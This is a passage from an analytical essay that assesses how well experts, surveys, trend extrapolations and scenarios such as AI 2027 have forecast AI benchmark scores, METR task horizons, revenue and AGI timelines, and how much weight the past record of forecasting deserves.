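Specialists came closer than superforecasters on all three benchmarks. If the percentages are the chances forecasters gave to a score at least as high as the actual one, the specialists' errors are unremarkable, because a good forecaster should see results in the top quarter of their range a quarter of the time. Combining the three benchmarks gives a p-value of about 0.28 for the specialists and 0.04 for the superforecasters. These p-values overstate the evidence against the forecasters, because general improvements in language models tend to raise all three scores.

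Experts recently underestimated how quickly AI would improve on a programming benchmark. In November and December 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute asked a panel of AI scientists, industry leaders, economists and superforecasters to predict the best score on LiveCodeBench Pro Hard, a set of difficult programming problems. According to the Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, the median expert predicted 14% for 2026 and 33% for the end of 2030. Soon after the survey closed, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33%, about five years ahead of the median forecast.

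A reader commenting on the Forecasting Research Institute's post pointed out that the set had only 15 problems. GPT-5.2 solved five, and the forecast of 14% amounts to about two. With so few problems, a score of 33% is compatible with an underlying success rate from about 15% to 58%. The forecast was also for the best score by any model, so one lucky run could determine the result. The experts almost certainly expected progress to be too slow, but the result is weaker evidence that they were off by five years than it first appears.

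### A survey that did better

Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* describes a survey in which 421 people forecast how AI would develop during 2025. Most respondents were newsletter subscribers or social media followers of AI Digest, which ran the survey. They expected fast progress, and half thought that by 2030 machines would do every task better and more cheaply than human workers.

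The next table gives their median forecasts. The last column, calculated from Epoch AI's figures, is the actual increase divided by the predicted increase, so a value above 1 means the forecasters underestimated the increase.

| Target | Starting value | Median forecast | Outcome | Actual increase ÷ predicted increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine learning research problems) | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 | 1.1 |
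| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 24% | 40% | 40.7% | 1.0 |
| OSWorld (simple computer tasks) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% | 1.4 |
| Cybench (cybersecurity competitions) | 35% | 62% | 82% | 1.7 |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing real software) | 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% | 0.6 |
| Annualized revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion | 2.3 |
| Americans naming technology as the country's most important problem | 0.45% | 2% | 0.625% | 0.1 |

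The benchmark forecasts were good overall. For Cybench, Epoch AI suggests that some respondents failed to extend the existing trend and that others expected companies to avoid publishing high hacking scores. For SWE-bench Verified, faulty test problems may have lowered scores. OpenAI published an audit in February 2026 of 138 problems that models often failed, and The Decoder reported that at least 59.4% of them had tests that rejected correct solutions. Those faulty problems make up about 16% of the benchmark's 500, so a score of 88% may have been hard to reach legitimately.

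The revenue forecast was too low partly because the survey gave respondents an old figure for OpenAI. This put the three companies' combined revenue at the end of 2024 at $4.7 billion, when it was closer to $6.4 billion. But many respondents also expected revenue only to double or triple, and it grew almost fivefold. Even tripling the correct figure gives only $19.2 billion.

Respondents also gave only a 30% chance that OpenAI would raise its rating of chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks from medium to high, which it did. For two other risk ratings, they gave the actual outcome more than a 50% chance.

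Survey respondents who expected human-level machines by 2030 tended to predict higher benchmark scores than the other respondents. The two groups were about equally accurate, so the results give little reason to prefer either group's longer-range views.

Experts who choose their own questions can also do fairly well over one year. The State of AI Report, an annual review, graded 69 of its own predictions from 2018 to 2025 and counted 33 hits, 13 partial hits and 23 misses, a success rate of 48%, or 57% with half credit for the partial hits. RAND's panel had a 17% success rate, but it was forecasting decades ahead, and outsiders graded its forecasts under stricter rules.

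Bolder public claims did worse. *2025 in AI predictions* checked statements by well-known people in the field. Elon Musk predicted that AI would probably be smarter than any single human in 2025, and the review rated this "mostly false". Another forecaster gave a 60% chance that an OpenAI model would solve one of the Millennium Prize problems in mathematics that year, but none did.

### Extending METR's trend

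METR, an organization that evaluates AI systems, measures the length of the software tasks a model can complete by how long they would take a skilled person. A model's *50% task horizon* is the task length at which it succeeds half the time. In early 2025, METR's published trend showed this horizon doubling about every seven months.

The trend gave a simple forecast for the following year. In *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), METR put the horizon of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025, at 60 minutes. Extending the trend by 12 months gives:

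60 minutes × 2^(12/7) ≈ 197 minutes, or 3.3 hours

Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, had a horizon of about 12 hours, according to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (2026). That is 3.7 times the forecast.

The error can also be measured in time, as in the 2018 study. At one doubling every seven months, models would have needed 25 months to get from one hour to 12, but they took about 12 months. This forecast would have failed the study's 30% rule, because it was off by about 13 months and the rule would have allowed seven and a half.

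The measurements are uncertain, but the errors are probably too small to make the forecast accurate. METR changed its set of test tasks in January 2026, which raised the horizon of Claude Opus 4.5 by about 11%, from 4 hours 49 minutes to 5 hours 20 minutes. In March, METR corrected its statistical model, which cut the values for recent systems by up to 20%. If the figure for Opus 4.6 were still 20% too high, its horizon would be 9.6 hours, nearly three times the forecast. METR also considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks, so values approaching this limit should be read with caution.

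Extending a different part of the same data would have produced a very different forecast. The next table starts from 60 minutes in February 2025 and applies the doubling times METR calculated in January 2026.

| Data used for the trend | Doubling time | Forecast for February 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days | 3.6 hours |
| Since 2023 | 131 days | 6.9 hours |
| Since 2024 | 89 days | 17 hours |

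The actual outcome, 12 hours, falls between the last two forecasts. But nobody could have used these exact rates in February 2025, because calculating them requires data on models released later. Forecasters who use quantitative trend analysis must still judge which past period will be the best guide, and here that choice changes the forecast by a factor of almost five.

Forecasters who followed the data closely also had to revise their estimates. In *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026) shortened their estimates of the task horizon's doubling time from 5.5 months to between 4 and 4.5 months. Even a four-month doubling time, applied from February 2025, gives a task horizon of only eight hours by February 2026. *Hurtling through 2026* (2026) reports that a mid-January forecast of the task horizon for 2026 already looked clearly too conservative by early March.

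### Scenarios and models

Daniel Kokotajlo and his colleagues at the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, published the scenario *AI 2027* in April 2025. It describes AI systems taking over programming and then AI research, leading to superintelligence in 2027. It also gives figures for particular dates, some of which have passed.

In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026), the AI Futures Project compared the speed of actual progress with the speed it had predicted in its AI 2027 scenario. It estimated that progress overall was about 65% as fast as predicted.

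| Target | *AI 2027* | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified, mid-2025 | 85% | 74.5% |
| OpenAI's annualized revenue, end of 2025 | $18 billion | About $20 billion |
| A $500 billion valuation for the leading company | June 2025 | October 2025 |
| Growth in computing power | – | Mostly on pace |
| AI's speed-up of software research | – | Behind pace |

The overall figure depends on how the results are combined. Seven of the 15 predictions concerned computing power, which the graders considered less informative about AI progress, so they averaged within each category first. This gave 58% to 66%. Counting every prediction equally would have given a mean of 75% and a median of 84%.

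Some of the grades are uncertain, including the one for the speed-up of software research. The forecasters had overestimated how much AI was already helping programmers in early 2025. METR then ran a randomized trial in which experienced developers took longer when they could use AI tools. The AI Futures Project told a reader that its estimate for late 2025 was about what it had originally assumed for the start of the year. The low grade therefore partly reflects a wrong starting point rather than slow progress since then.

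METR's 80% horizon, the task length at which a model succeeds four times out of five, grew at 1.04 times the pace of a central trajectory from the forecasters' model. It grew at only 0.66 times the pace in the graph they originally published, which contained an error.

Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, graded the scenario again in August. They estimated that events were moving at 70–90% of the scenario's pace and used 75% as a working figure. Some of the increase from 65% to 75% may have come from dropping older predictions, including the mid-2025 benchmark scores, on which the scenario had done badly. Their largest error was on public concern about AI, which had not risen in the survey they used, though they wondered whether they had picked a poor measure. They also acknowledged that China had not consolidated its AI projects as the scenario described.

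The forecasters graded their own predictions and had some freedom in choosing what to count and how. They published the predictions and their verdicts in a spreadsheet, so others can check them.

Under the 2018 study's rules, a forecast would fail if progress ran at 65% of the predicted pace, because the event would take 54% longer than forecast, well outside the 30% window. At 75%, the event would take 33% longer and the forecast would narrowly fail. At 90%, it would take 11% longer and the forecast would succeed.

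Slower progress than in the AI 2027 scenario doesn't by itself show that the team's central forecast was wrong. *Introducing AI 2027*, an Astral Codex Ten post by one of the scenario's co-authors, describes the scenario as roughly an 80th-percentile case for speed, so the team thought slower progress was more likely. Lifland's median date for a superhuman programmer was 2030, about three years later than the scenario's.

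Astral Codex Ten also says that Kokotajlo got nearly everything right in a scenario he wrote in 2021 about the years up to 2026. Among the exceptions, he expected AI to beat people at the negotiation game Diplomacy in 2025 and the United States to restrict chip exports to China in mid-2024, but both happened in late 2022. A sympathetic reader may give him credit for foreseeing these events, but the 2018 study would count both forecasts as failures because the events happened much earlier than he predicted. He also expected a rise in AI-generated propaganda that did not happen.

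Ajeya Cotra's "biological anchors" model estimates when developers will be able to afford enough computation for very advanced AI. Its main forecast is not yet due, but its inputs can be checked. A retrospective, quoted by a reader in the discussion of *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions*, found that Cotra had been close on spending and the price of computation. But she assumed that better algorithms would raise efficiency by 30% a year, and the actual figure was about 200%. Over five years, efficiency would grow 3.7-fold at the first rate and 243-fold at the second. Cotra had taken her estimate mainly from research on an old image-recognition task, where the easy improvements had already been made. The estimate still rested largely on her judgment, and a complex model can depend heavily on one such input.

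### Conflicting evidence from November 2026

In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) say they now think their model, which came after the *AI 2027* scenario, underestimated the pace of AI progress. Until recently, the main criticism of *AI 2027* was that it overestimated that pace. METR had estimated that AI progress at Anthropic was about twice as fast as its historical rate, and that AI itself caused perhaps 80% of the acceleration. Lifland and colleagues calculate from this that AI sped up progress 1.7-fold. Less than three months earlier, even the most aggressive version of their model had given less than a 4% chance of a speed-up that large by November. If METR is right, this acceleration is five months ahead of *AI 2027*.

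But METR's figure is an estimate, and METR would not be surprised if the overall rate were anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times the historical one. If it were 1.3 times and AI were credited with the same share, the speed-up would be only about 1.2. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, adds that Anthropic made METR redact the most compelling evidence from its report. He also cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who found that increased spending and other inputs could explain much of the acceleration.

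Naam argues that *AI 2027* greatly overestimated what AI can do in real work. Using company data and adjusting for unclear tasks and faulty tools, he calculates that AI models succeed 80% of the time on tasks of about nine minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI. He estimates that the scenario's task lengths are more than 100 times too long.

Naam's figures are better evidence against using benchmark forecasts to predict how much work companies can hand over to AI than against the original forecast, because that forecast used METR-style tasks. METR bases task lengths on how long a generally skilled programmer takes, and a specialist might finish the same task in as little as a tenth of that time. The scenario's forecasters had also warned of a gap between benchmarks and real work.

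### Which forecasts were too slow and which too fast

Three of the collections cover several kinds of target, so their errors can be compared directly.

| Target | Metaculus tournament | Survey for 2025 | *AI 2027* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmark scores | Too slow | Two about right, two too slow, one too fast | Too fast on SWE-bench Verified |
| Computing power | Too fast | – | Mostly about right |
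| Economic measures | Slightly too fast, possibly by chance | Revenue much too slow | Revenue slightly too slow, valuation too fast |
| Research papers or public concern | Too fast | Too fast | Too fast |

The survey and the scenario both forecast SWE-bench Verified scores, company revenue and public concern, and on each one they were wrong in the same direction. This suggests that what was being forecast mattered more than whether people answered a survey or wrote a scenario. However, the AI Futures Project helped write up the survey, and the two groups of forecasters probably shared many assumptions.

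Accuracy also seems to depend on who makes the forecast. The Forecasting Research Institute's experts and superforecasters underestimated the speed of progress on all four benchmarks described above, while the survey's respondents, who expected rapid progress, were often close. But the respondents were forecasting different benchmarks, and only a year ahead.

Epoch AI suggests that forecasts of real-world effects did worse partly because respondents had less good data to extrapolate. This explanation fits the forecasts of public concern better than those of revenue, because past revenue figures existed but growth suddenly accelerated.

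Forecasts of METR's task horizon allow the closest comparison of methods on a single measure. The seven-month doubling trend predicted much slower growth than occurred, while the central trajectory from the *AI 2027* model matched the actual pace almost exactly. But the first comparison uses the 50% horizon and the second uses the 80% horizon. The graders also used a trajectory chosen because it led to a superhuman programmer by March 2027, whereas the model's median forecast was December 2028.

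## Applying the findings to AI timelines that cannot yet be checked

Researchers could compare forecasts of METR's task horizon with the outcome because METR had measured it. They can't yet do this for forecasts of *artificial general intelligence* (AGI), which roughly means AI that can do most of the work people do at least as well as they can. Some current timelines expect AGI in the early 2030s and others around 2050. The record of verified forecasts seems to offer a way to choose between them:

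1. Forecasts from trend analysis came true more often than forecasts from experts.
2. Forecasts about computers came true more often than forecasts about most other technologies.
3. AI timelines that extend trends are both trend forecasts and computer forecasts.
4. These timelines therefore deserve more trust than surveys of AI experts.

The evidence on methods and on computers gives this argument some support. The argument is weakest where it assumes that a forecast of when AGI will arrive is a trend forecast in the same sense as a forecast of population or solar prices.

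### The best case for trends and for computers

The 2018 study found success rates of 49% for quantitative trends and 17% for expert sourcing, but the second figure comes almost entirely from RAND's panel. Comparisons with less confounding are more convincing evidence for trends. Statistical models came closer than experts to the actual costs of five of six energy technologies, and simple extrapolations beat Tetlock's political experts. Armstrong, Sotala and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2014), in *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions*, also concluded from case studies that models were better than expert judgment.

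However, the cost models and political extrapolations predicted things that people had already measured or observed many times, whereas nobody has observed the arrival of AGI.

Surveys also have a reasonable defense. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), which reports a survey of AI researchers, acknowledges that political experts have a poor forecasting record but argues that long-term progress in computer hardware, genomics and solar energy has been very regular, even though individual breakthroughs are unpredictable. AI performance on some tasks has followed trends too, and experts can use those trends when they answer. Averaging many answers removes some individual errors. If respondents do extend trends, a survey is partly a trend forecast, so the record of past forecasts gives less reason to prefer one method over the other.

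The best argument for treating AI timelines as computer forecasts is that AI progress depends heavily on computing power. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) reports that the computation used to train leading models has grown four- to sixfold a year since 2010. Language models drafted most of this RAND review, and its human authors checked it. A forecast of training computation resembles the hardware forecasts that did well in the past. A forecast of AGI also requires assuming that enough computation will produce it, and the accuracy of past computer forecasts isn't evidence for that assumption.

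NASA's volume on information management, the most accurate of the 2018 study's quantitative trend documents, fits both classes. This is the closest the study comes to directly supporting the argument, but the evidence is a single document whose label is doubtful.

### How the 2018 rules would treat current timelines

AI Impacts, a research group that studies AI forecasts, runs one of the best-known surveys of AI researchers. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues) describes the October 2023 round, in which 2,778 researchers took part. Their median date for a 50% chance of machines outperforming people at every task was 2047. In the newest survey, that date is 2042.

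The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports a spring 2026 survey with a demanding standard for AGI, which required AI to be better than a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI exists. Assuming this happens, the experts' median forecast for the date was 2050 and the superforecasters' was 2047.

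In July 2026, Metaculus's question list showed a date of October 2032 for the first general AI system, under that question's own detailed criteria. The AI Futures Project forecasts milestones such as a superhuman programmer. The median for that milestone was December 2028 in its original 2025 model, and it has since revised its models.

| Timeline | Median date | How forecasters reach it | Nearest label in the 2018 study |
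|---|---|---|---|
| AI Impacts survey | 2042 | Researchers' judgment, possibly using trends | Expert sourcing |
| Forecasting Research Institute panel | 2050, if AGI arrives before 2100 | Judgment of experts from several fields | Expert sourcing |
| Metaculus | October 2032 | Combined forecasts of many people, who can use any method | Expert sourcing or multiple methods |
| AI Futures Project, 2025 model | December 2028 | A measured trend, equations for AI's effect on research, and judgment | Models or multiple methods |

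None of the four is purely quantitative trend analysis. The AI Futures model comes closest because it extends METR's task horizon, but it also relies on judgments about what horizon a superhuman programmer needs and how much AI will speed up research. "Multiple methods" may be the most accurate label, but the 2018 study has too few forecasts in that class to help.

Forecasters using different methods can also draw on the same information. Metaculus forecasters can read the surveys and the AI Futures models, and survey respondents can look at METR's charts. Sarma and colleagues note that surveys, forecasting platforms and models based on computing power have all moved towards earlier dates, and say that agreement among independent methods strengthens the evidence. The agreement is weaker evidence than they suggest if everyone is reacting to the same few charts.

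Mullins would also have excluded all four timelines from the 2018 study, because a median date is a claim with a 50% probability and the study does not count such claims as forecasts. The study's success rates therefore come from a different kind of statement than the ones these forecasters made.

The study also includes only forecasts made at least ten years ahead. The Metaculus date was only about six years away in July 2026, and the AI Futures date was less than four years away when the model came out. Of these timelines, only those from the expert surveys meet that minimum. Someone defending the trend-based timelines could cite the 2011 and 2012 defense studies, which included shorter forecasts and whose results also favored quantitative methods.

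An analyst could try to get around the exclusion of 50% claims by using another probability from the same forecast, but the results can be absurd. If the panel's medians combine like one person's probabilities, an 80% chance of AGI before 2100 and a 50% chance that it comes by 2050 if it comes at all give:

0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4

The panel therefore gives about a 40% chance of AGI by 2050. Under the 2018 rules, this is low enough to count as a prediction that AGI will not arrive by then, while the 80% chance before 2100 counts as a prediction that it will arrive before 2100. If analysts treated "before 2100" the way they treated "by the year 2000", they would score it as a forecast for 2100 itself, with a window from about 2078 to 2122.

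If AGI arrives in 2050, the panel's median date, the panel would count as wrong under the rules about both 2050, because the event happened, and 2100, because it happened too early. A Brier score would be more sensible, giving a small penalty for the 80% forecast and a larger one for the 40% forecast.

The panel's 2050 date assumes that AGI arrives this century. Without that assumption, the same calculation puts the panel's median later than 2050, at the date by which 62.5% of the arrivals before 2100 would have happened. People who compare the panel's 2050 with AI Impacts' 2042 are comparing a conditional date with an unconditional one.

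### What level counts as general AI

Trend analysis predicts a measured quantity. To predict when AGI will arrive from a trend, a forecaster also has to judge what value of that quantity would be the threshold for AGI. The past success of trend analysis doesn't show how well forecasters make this second judgment.

METR's task horizon shows how much the judgment matters. Claude Opus 4.6 had a 50% horizon of about 12 hours in February 2026. If the horizon doubles every *D* months, the number of months until it reaches *H* hours is:

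*D* × log₂(*H* / 12)

The table applies this to three possible requirements for AGI, using a recent estimate of the doubling time and the older estimate of seven months. A year here means 2,000 working hours.

| Task horizon required | Doubling every 4 months | Doubling every 7 months |
|---|---|---|
| One working month (167 hours) | May 2027 | April 2028 |
| One working year (2,000 hours) | July 2028 | May 2030 |
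| Ten working years (20,000 hours) | August 2029 | May 2032 |

The dates differ by up to five years, although they are all based on the same measurement. Each is a forecast of AGI only if the chosen horizon is sufficient for AGI.

The table also supports the best defense of trend-based timelines, which is that a rough judgment about the threshold may be good enough when a quantity grows this quickly. Requiring a horizon ten times longer delays the date by only 13 months if the horizon doubles every four months, and by 23 months if it doubles every seven. Being unsure by a factor of 100 about the required horizon therefore makes the date uncertain by only two to four years. For a quantity that doubled every ten years, the same uncertainty would amount to more than 60 years.

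This defense works only if AGI corresponds to some point on the scale. METR's tasks involve software, and a model that completes year-long programming projects half the time might still be poor at teaching, managing people or learning a new job. Sarma and colleagues warn that AI may remain exceptional in some areas and weak in others. In that case, the horizon could pass every level in the table without AGI arriving.

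*How We're Predicting AI* (Armstrong and Sotala, 2012) describes a similar problem with "Moore's law hence AI" predictions, in which AI arrives when computers reach some level, often set by comparison with the brain. It argues that people can predict progress quite well when it depends on steady work and money, but not when it needs new insights. Extending a trend gives a good date for AGI only if steady work is enough, and forecasters often don't argue that it is.

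Some AI researchers expect larger versions of current systems, with gradual improvements, to reach AGI. Others, such as the deep learning pioneer Yann LeCun, think language models lack essential abilities, including planning and an internal model of the world. More or better trend data can't settle this disagreement, because both sides can accept the same measurements.

Surveys have threshold problems too. In the 2023 AI Impacts survey, the median date for machines outperforming people at every task was 2047, but the date for full automation of labor was 2116. These targets sound similar, since machines that were better at every task could do most jobs. The 69-year gap suggests that respondents' dates depend heavily on the wording. According to Sarma and colleagues, even different ways of asking about the same target can move the answer by 10 to 15 years.

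The pattern also appears among superforecasters. *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?* reports answers from participants in the Forecasting Research Institute's tournament on long-term risks. The superforecasters gave a 13% chance by 2070 of AI that could cheaply replace human labor or cause an equally profound transformation, but only a 3.8% chance of a year in which world output was more than 15% above its previous record. Both forecasts are old and are weak evidence of what these people would answer now, but the gap between them shows how much a definition can matter.

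On Metaculus, the forecast date for a "weakly general" AI system was August 2028, about four years before the date for the first general system. Sarma and colleagues point out that forecasting platforms have to choose verifiable criteria, which tends to make the target narrower and the date earlier.

The 18-year gap between Metaculus's forecast of 2032 and the panel's forecast of 2050 could therefore come from different definitions rather than different methods. Researchers would have to ask both groups about the same target to find out.

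### Earlier predictions of human-level AI

A critic could compare AI timelines with past predictions of human-level AI instead of with trend forecasts or forecasts about computers. That comparison makes early dates look much less trustworthy.

Armstrong and Sotala analyzed 257 AI predictions going back to 1950, collected by two researchers at the Singularity Institute, now called the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. Of these predictions, 95 gave a date for AI with human-like abilities. Armstrong reduced each to a single year. He used the midpoint if the predictor gave a range, the year with a 50% chance if there was one, and the median expert's answer if the prediction came from a group. If someone predicted only partial AI or superintelligent AI, Armstrong used that date unadjusted.

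These rules keep the 50% claims that Mullins's rules exclude, which makes them better suited to timelines. But they also combine different thresholds, so some of the disagreement in the data may arise because people were predicting different things.

The dates varied widely, often by 50 years or more. The most common range was 16 to 25 years after the prediction, which included 21 of the 62 predictions labeled expert (34%) and 13 of the 33 labeled non-expert (39%). Armstrong and Sotala concluded that experts' predictions looked like everyone else's. They found little support for another popular theory, that people expect AI to arrive near the end of their own lives. Only 12 of 55 predictions fell within five years of the predictor's expected death.

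There is reason to expect experts to be poor at predicting when AGI will arrive. People develop good judgment on tasks that they repeat often and where they soon learn whether they were right, and predicting AGI meets neither condition. The lack of feedback is also a reason to doubt trend-based timelines, because whoever decides what task horizon is enough for AGI doesn't learn whether that decision was right either.

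Armstrong and Sotala's comparison of experts and non-experts was based on a mistake. Grace (2016) reported in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012* that the published data did not record who was an expert. Armstrong and Sotala appear to have misread a column showing whether a prediction relied on "expert authority", meaning an expert's unexplained intuition or a non-expert's use of expert opinion. An AI researcher who gave a detailed argument could therefore count as a non-expert. Several people, including the inventor Ray Kurzweil and the roboticist Rodney Brooks, appeared in both groups. Armstrong and Sotala acknowledged the error.

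Armstrong then compared four groups that reflect what people actually did. AI Impacts' *Can AI researchers say anything useful about when strong AI will arrive?* gives the results:

| Group | Predicted AI in 10–25 years | Predicted AI in more than 75 years |
|---|---|---|
| AGI researchers | 54% | 8% |
| Other AI researchers | 27% | 23% |
| Futurists | 47% | 20% |
| Other people | 13% | 50% |
| All | 36% | 22% |

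The groups are small, and Armstrong called the data "incredibly sparse", but the groups' predictions differ considerably. AI Impacts' *Group Differences in AI Predictions* ranks the predictions within each group from earliest to latest and compares those at the same rank. Among predictions made since 2000, AGI researchers' dates were earlier than other AI researchers' by about five years at the early end of the ranking and by at least 60 years at the late end. Other AI researchers' dates were at least a decade earlier than those of people outside the field.

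The corrected results show that people's predictions vary with their field, but not that specialists are more accurate. The differences may arise because AGI researchers know more, or because people who already expect AGI soon are more likely to work on it. AI Impacts' *Accuracy of AI Predictions* estimates that studying a group selected for optimism could make the median date about two decades too early. Relying on predictions that people volunteer, rather than on surveys, could add a bias of less than a decade.

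Both of these biases apply to current timelines. The AI Impacts survey reduces the second by asking many researchers, whereas people who build and publish timeline models have chosen to work on the subject. This doesn't make their models wrong, but they may also differ from survey respondents in ways other than their interest in trends.

The cluster at 16 to 25 years is harder to interpret. The dates from the 2023 survey and from the panel in 2026 were both 24 years away. Experts may be repeating an old habit of choosing dates in this range, but either date could also be right. Survey answers don't always fall in the range, since the median in AI Impacts' 2022 survey was 2060, or 38 years away.

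Armstrong and Sotala's collection includes only a small fraction of the predictions people have made. *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022) reports that by 2018 AI Impacts knew of about 1,300 public predictions of human-level AI, and that there had been 19 surveys since 1972.

### Why early dates dominate the record

When Armstrong and Sotala analyzed the 95 predictions in the collection, 15 had already failed and none had succeeded. A prediction of AGI's arrival can't come true until AGI arrives, so the only predictions that could be scored were those that had expected it too soon.

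Suppose that 100 people predict in 2025 when AGI will arrive, with 25 choosing each of 2030, 2035, 2045 and 2065, and that it arrives in 2043. The next table shows how their predictions score under the 2018 study's 30% window.

| Year of the check | Predictions with a known result | Successes |
|---|---|---|
| 2032 | 25 | 0 |
| 2039 | 50 | 0 |
| 2043 | 100 | 25 |

If AGI arrived in 2043, everyone's result would be known that year, because its arrival would also settle predictions of much later dates. In 2039, however, the record would show 50 failures out of 50, and a reader might conclude that nobody can predict AGI, even though a quarter of the people had chosen a date only two years from the right one.

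The same thing would happen if AGI arrived in 2030. Until then, the record would contain no successes, and early dates would seem discredited. Afterward, predictions of 2030 would be correct and all later ones would be wrong, so the record would favor early dates.

Armstrong and Sotala were struck by how closely the failed predictions resembled the others. Many in both groups gave a date about 20 years ahead. Selection affects this comparison too, because a prediction from 1970 could have failed by 2012 only if it gave a date less than 42 years ahead, so the longest-range predictions couldn't appear among the failures.

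A 1970s survey of computer scientists suggests that volunteered predictions gave a misleading picture of opinion at the time. The few public predictions from before 1980 mostly gave dates that were too early, but the survey covered about ten times as many people, and most of them did not expect human-level AI by 2014. Armstrong and Sotala's dataset appears to count the whole survey as one prediction.

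The 2018 study mostly avoids this problem, because nearly all the forecasts it used were for 2000 or earlier and were checked in 2018. Records of AI forecasts are more vulnerable, because people who grade a scenario such as *AI 2027* while it is still under way can assess only its early milestones. A forecaster who is right about the next two years may be wrong about the following five, or the reverse.

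### Muehlhauser's seven reasons for caution

Muehlhauser hoped to learn from old long-range forecasts but concluded that they had taught him little. He gave seven reasons, some of which are less of a problem for current AI timelines than for the documents he studied.

| Reason | Whether it applies to AI timelines |
|---|---|
| Forecasts are often too vague to judge | Partly: Metaculus publishes criteria, but people still use "AGI" in many senses |
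| The information needed to check them may be missing | Partly: companies may keep their most capable systems private |
| Forecasters rarely state how confident they are | Mostly solved: all four timelines above use probabilities |
| There is usually no simple baseline for comparison | Yes: no agreed simple method gives a date for AGI |
| Forecasters have weak or unclear incentives to be accurate | Partly: Metaculus scores forecasts, but the scores may be years away |
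| Studies rarely show what made some forecasts more accurate | Yes: nobody assigns timeline methods at random |
| Past forecasting may differ too much from the forecasting of interest | Yes: AGI would be a new kind of event |

Muehlhauser noticed that the old forecasting exercises rarely asked several people or teams to answer the same questions, so nobody could win by being more accurate than the others. Some studies that planned to score forecasts used rules that didn't reward people for reporting the probabilities they actually believed.

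His last reason is the most serious for the transfer argument. He illustrates it by comparing Tetlock's study with forecasts Open Philanthropy's staff made about their grants. Tetlock chose questions with clear answers and usable base rates, while the staff often wrote theirs quickly, about events that had no clear base rate or had never happened. But many of the staff had practiced estimating probabilities and knew Tetlock's results, which his participants could not have known. Muehlhauser couldn't tell whether these differences should make the staff more or less accurate overall.

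People who forecast AGI have better data, more practice with probabilities and faster computers than RAND's panel had in 1964. But AGI is harder to predict than the urban populations that demographers forecast, because the demographers knew how to define a city and had counted people in cities before.

### Whether a weak record is better than none

Someone could accept all seven reasons and still use the record. A planner who ignores it still has to decide how much weight to give each timeline, and may favor whoever writes most persuasively or has the most impressive job. Muehlhauser himself says that differences between past and present forecasting should not become an excuse for ignoring useful lessons. AI Impacts similarly considers AI predictions less reliable than many other kinds but thinks they could still be fairly informative when combined.

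This reply is reasonable as long as a weak record has only a weak effect. But people may choose whichever comparison supports the date they already prefer. An early date looks credible when grouped with computer trends and naive when grouped with past predictions of human-level AI. A fair use of the record would include both comparisons and treat neither as decisive.

To illustrate how much difference the record might make, suppose that a trend-based timeline gives a 60% chance of AGI by 2035 and a survey gives 25% (both figures are invented). With equal weights, the combined chance is 42.5%.

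One simple way to use the record is to weight each timeline by its method's past success rate. The 2018 study's rates of 49% for quantitative trends and 17% for expert sourcing give the trend-based timeline a weight of:

49 / (49 + 17) = 74%

The combined chance then rises to about 51%. But this treats the old success rates as if they applied fully to AGI. If there is only a one-in-four chance that they apply, and otherwise the weights should be equal, the weight on the trend-based timeline is:

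0.25 × 74% + 0.75 × 50% = 56%

The success rates also depend on how forecasting methods are labeled. If NASA's information management volume counted as expert sourcing, the rates across all verified forecasts would be 37% for trends and 33% for experts.

| Use of the record | Weight on the trend-based timeline | Combined chance of AGI by 2035 |
|---|---|---|
| Ignore it | 50% | 42.5% |
| Apply it fully, with the NASA volume relabeled | 53% | 43.5% |
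| Give it a one-in-four chance of applying | 56% | 44.6% |
| Apply it fully | 74% | 50.9% |

The one-in-four chance is a guess, and weighting by success rate is only one possible rule. Still, the table shows that a reader who takes the record seriously but doubts that it transfers should change their estimate by about two percentage points, and that even full confidence in the record adds only eight.

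A different definition of AGI could easily matter more. If a stricter definition lowered the trend-based estimate for 2035 from 60% to 40% and left the survey's at 25%, the equally weighted average would fall from 42.5% to 32.5%. Forecasters may therefore improve these timelines more by agreeing on a definition of AGI than by settling which method was more accurate in the past.
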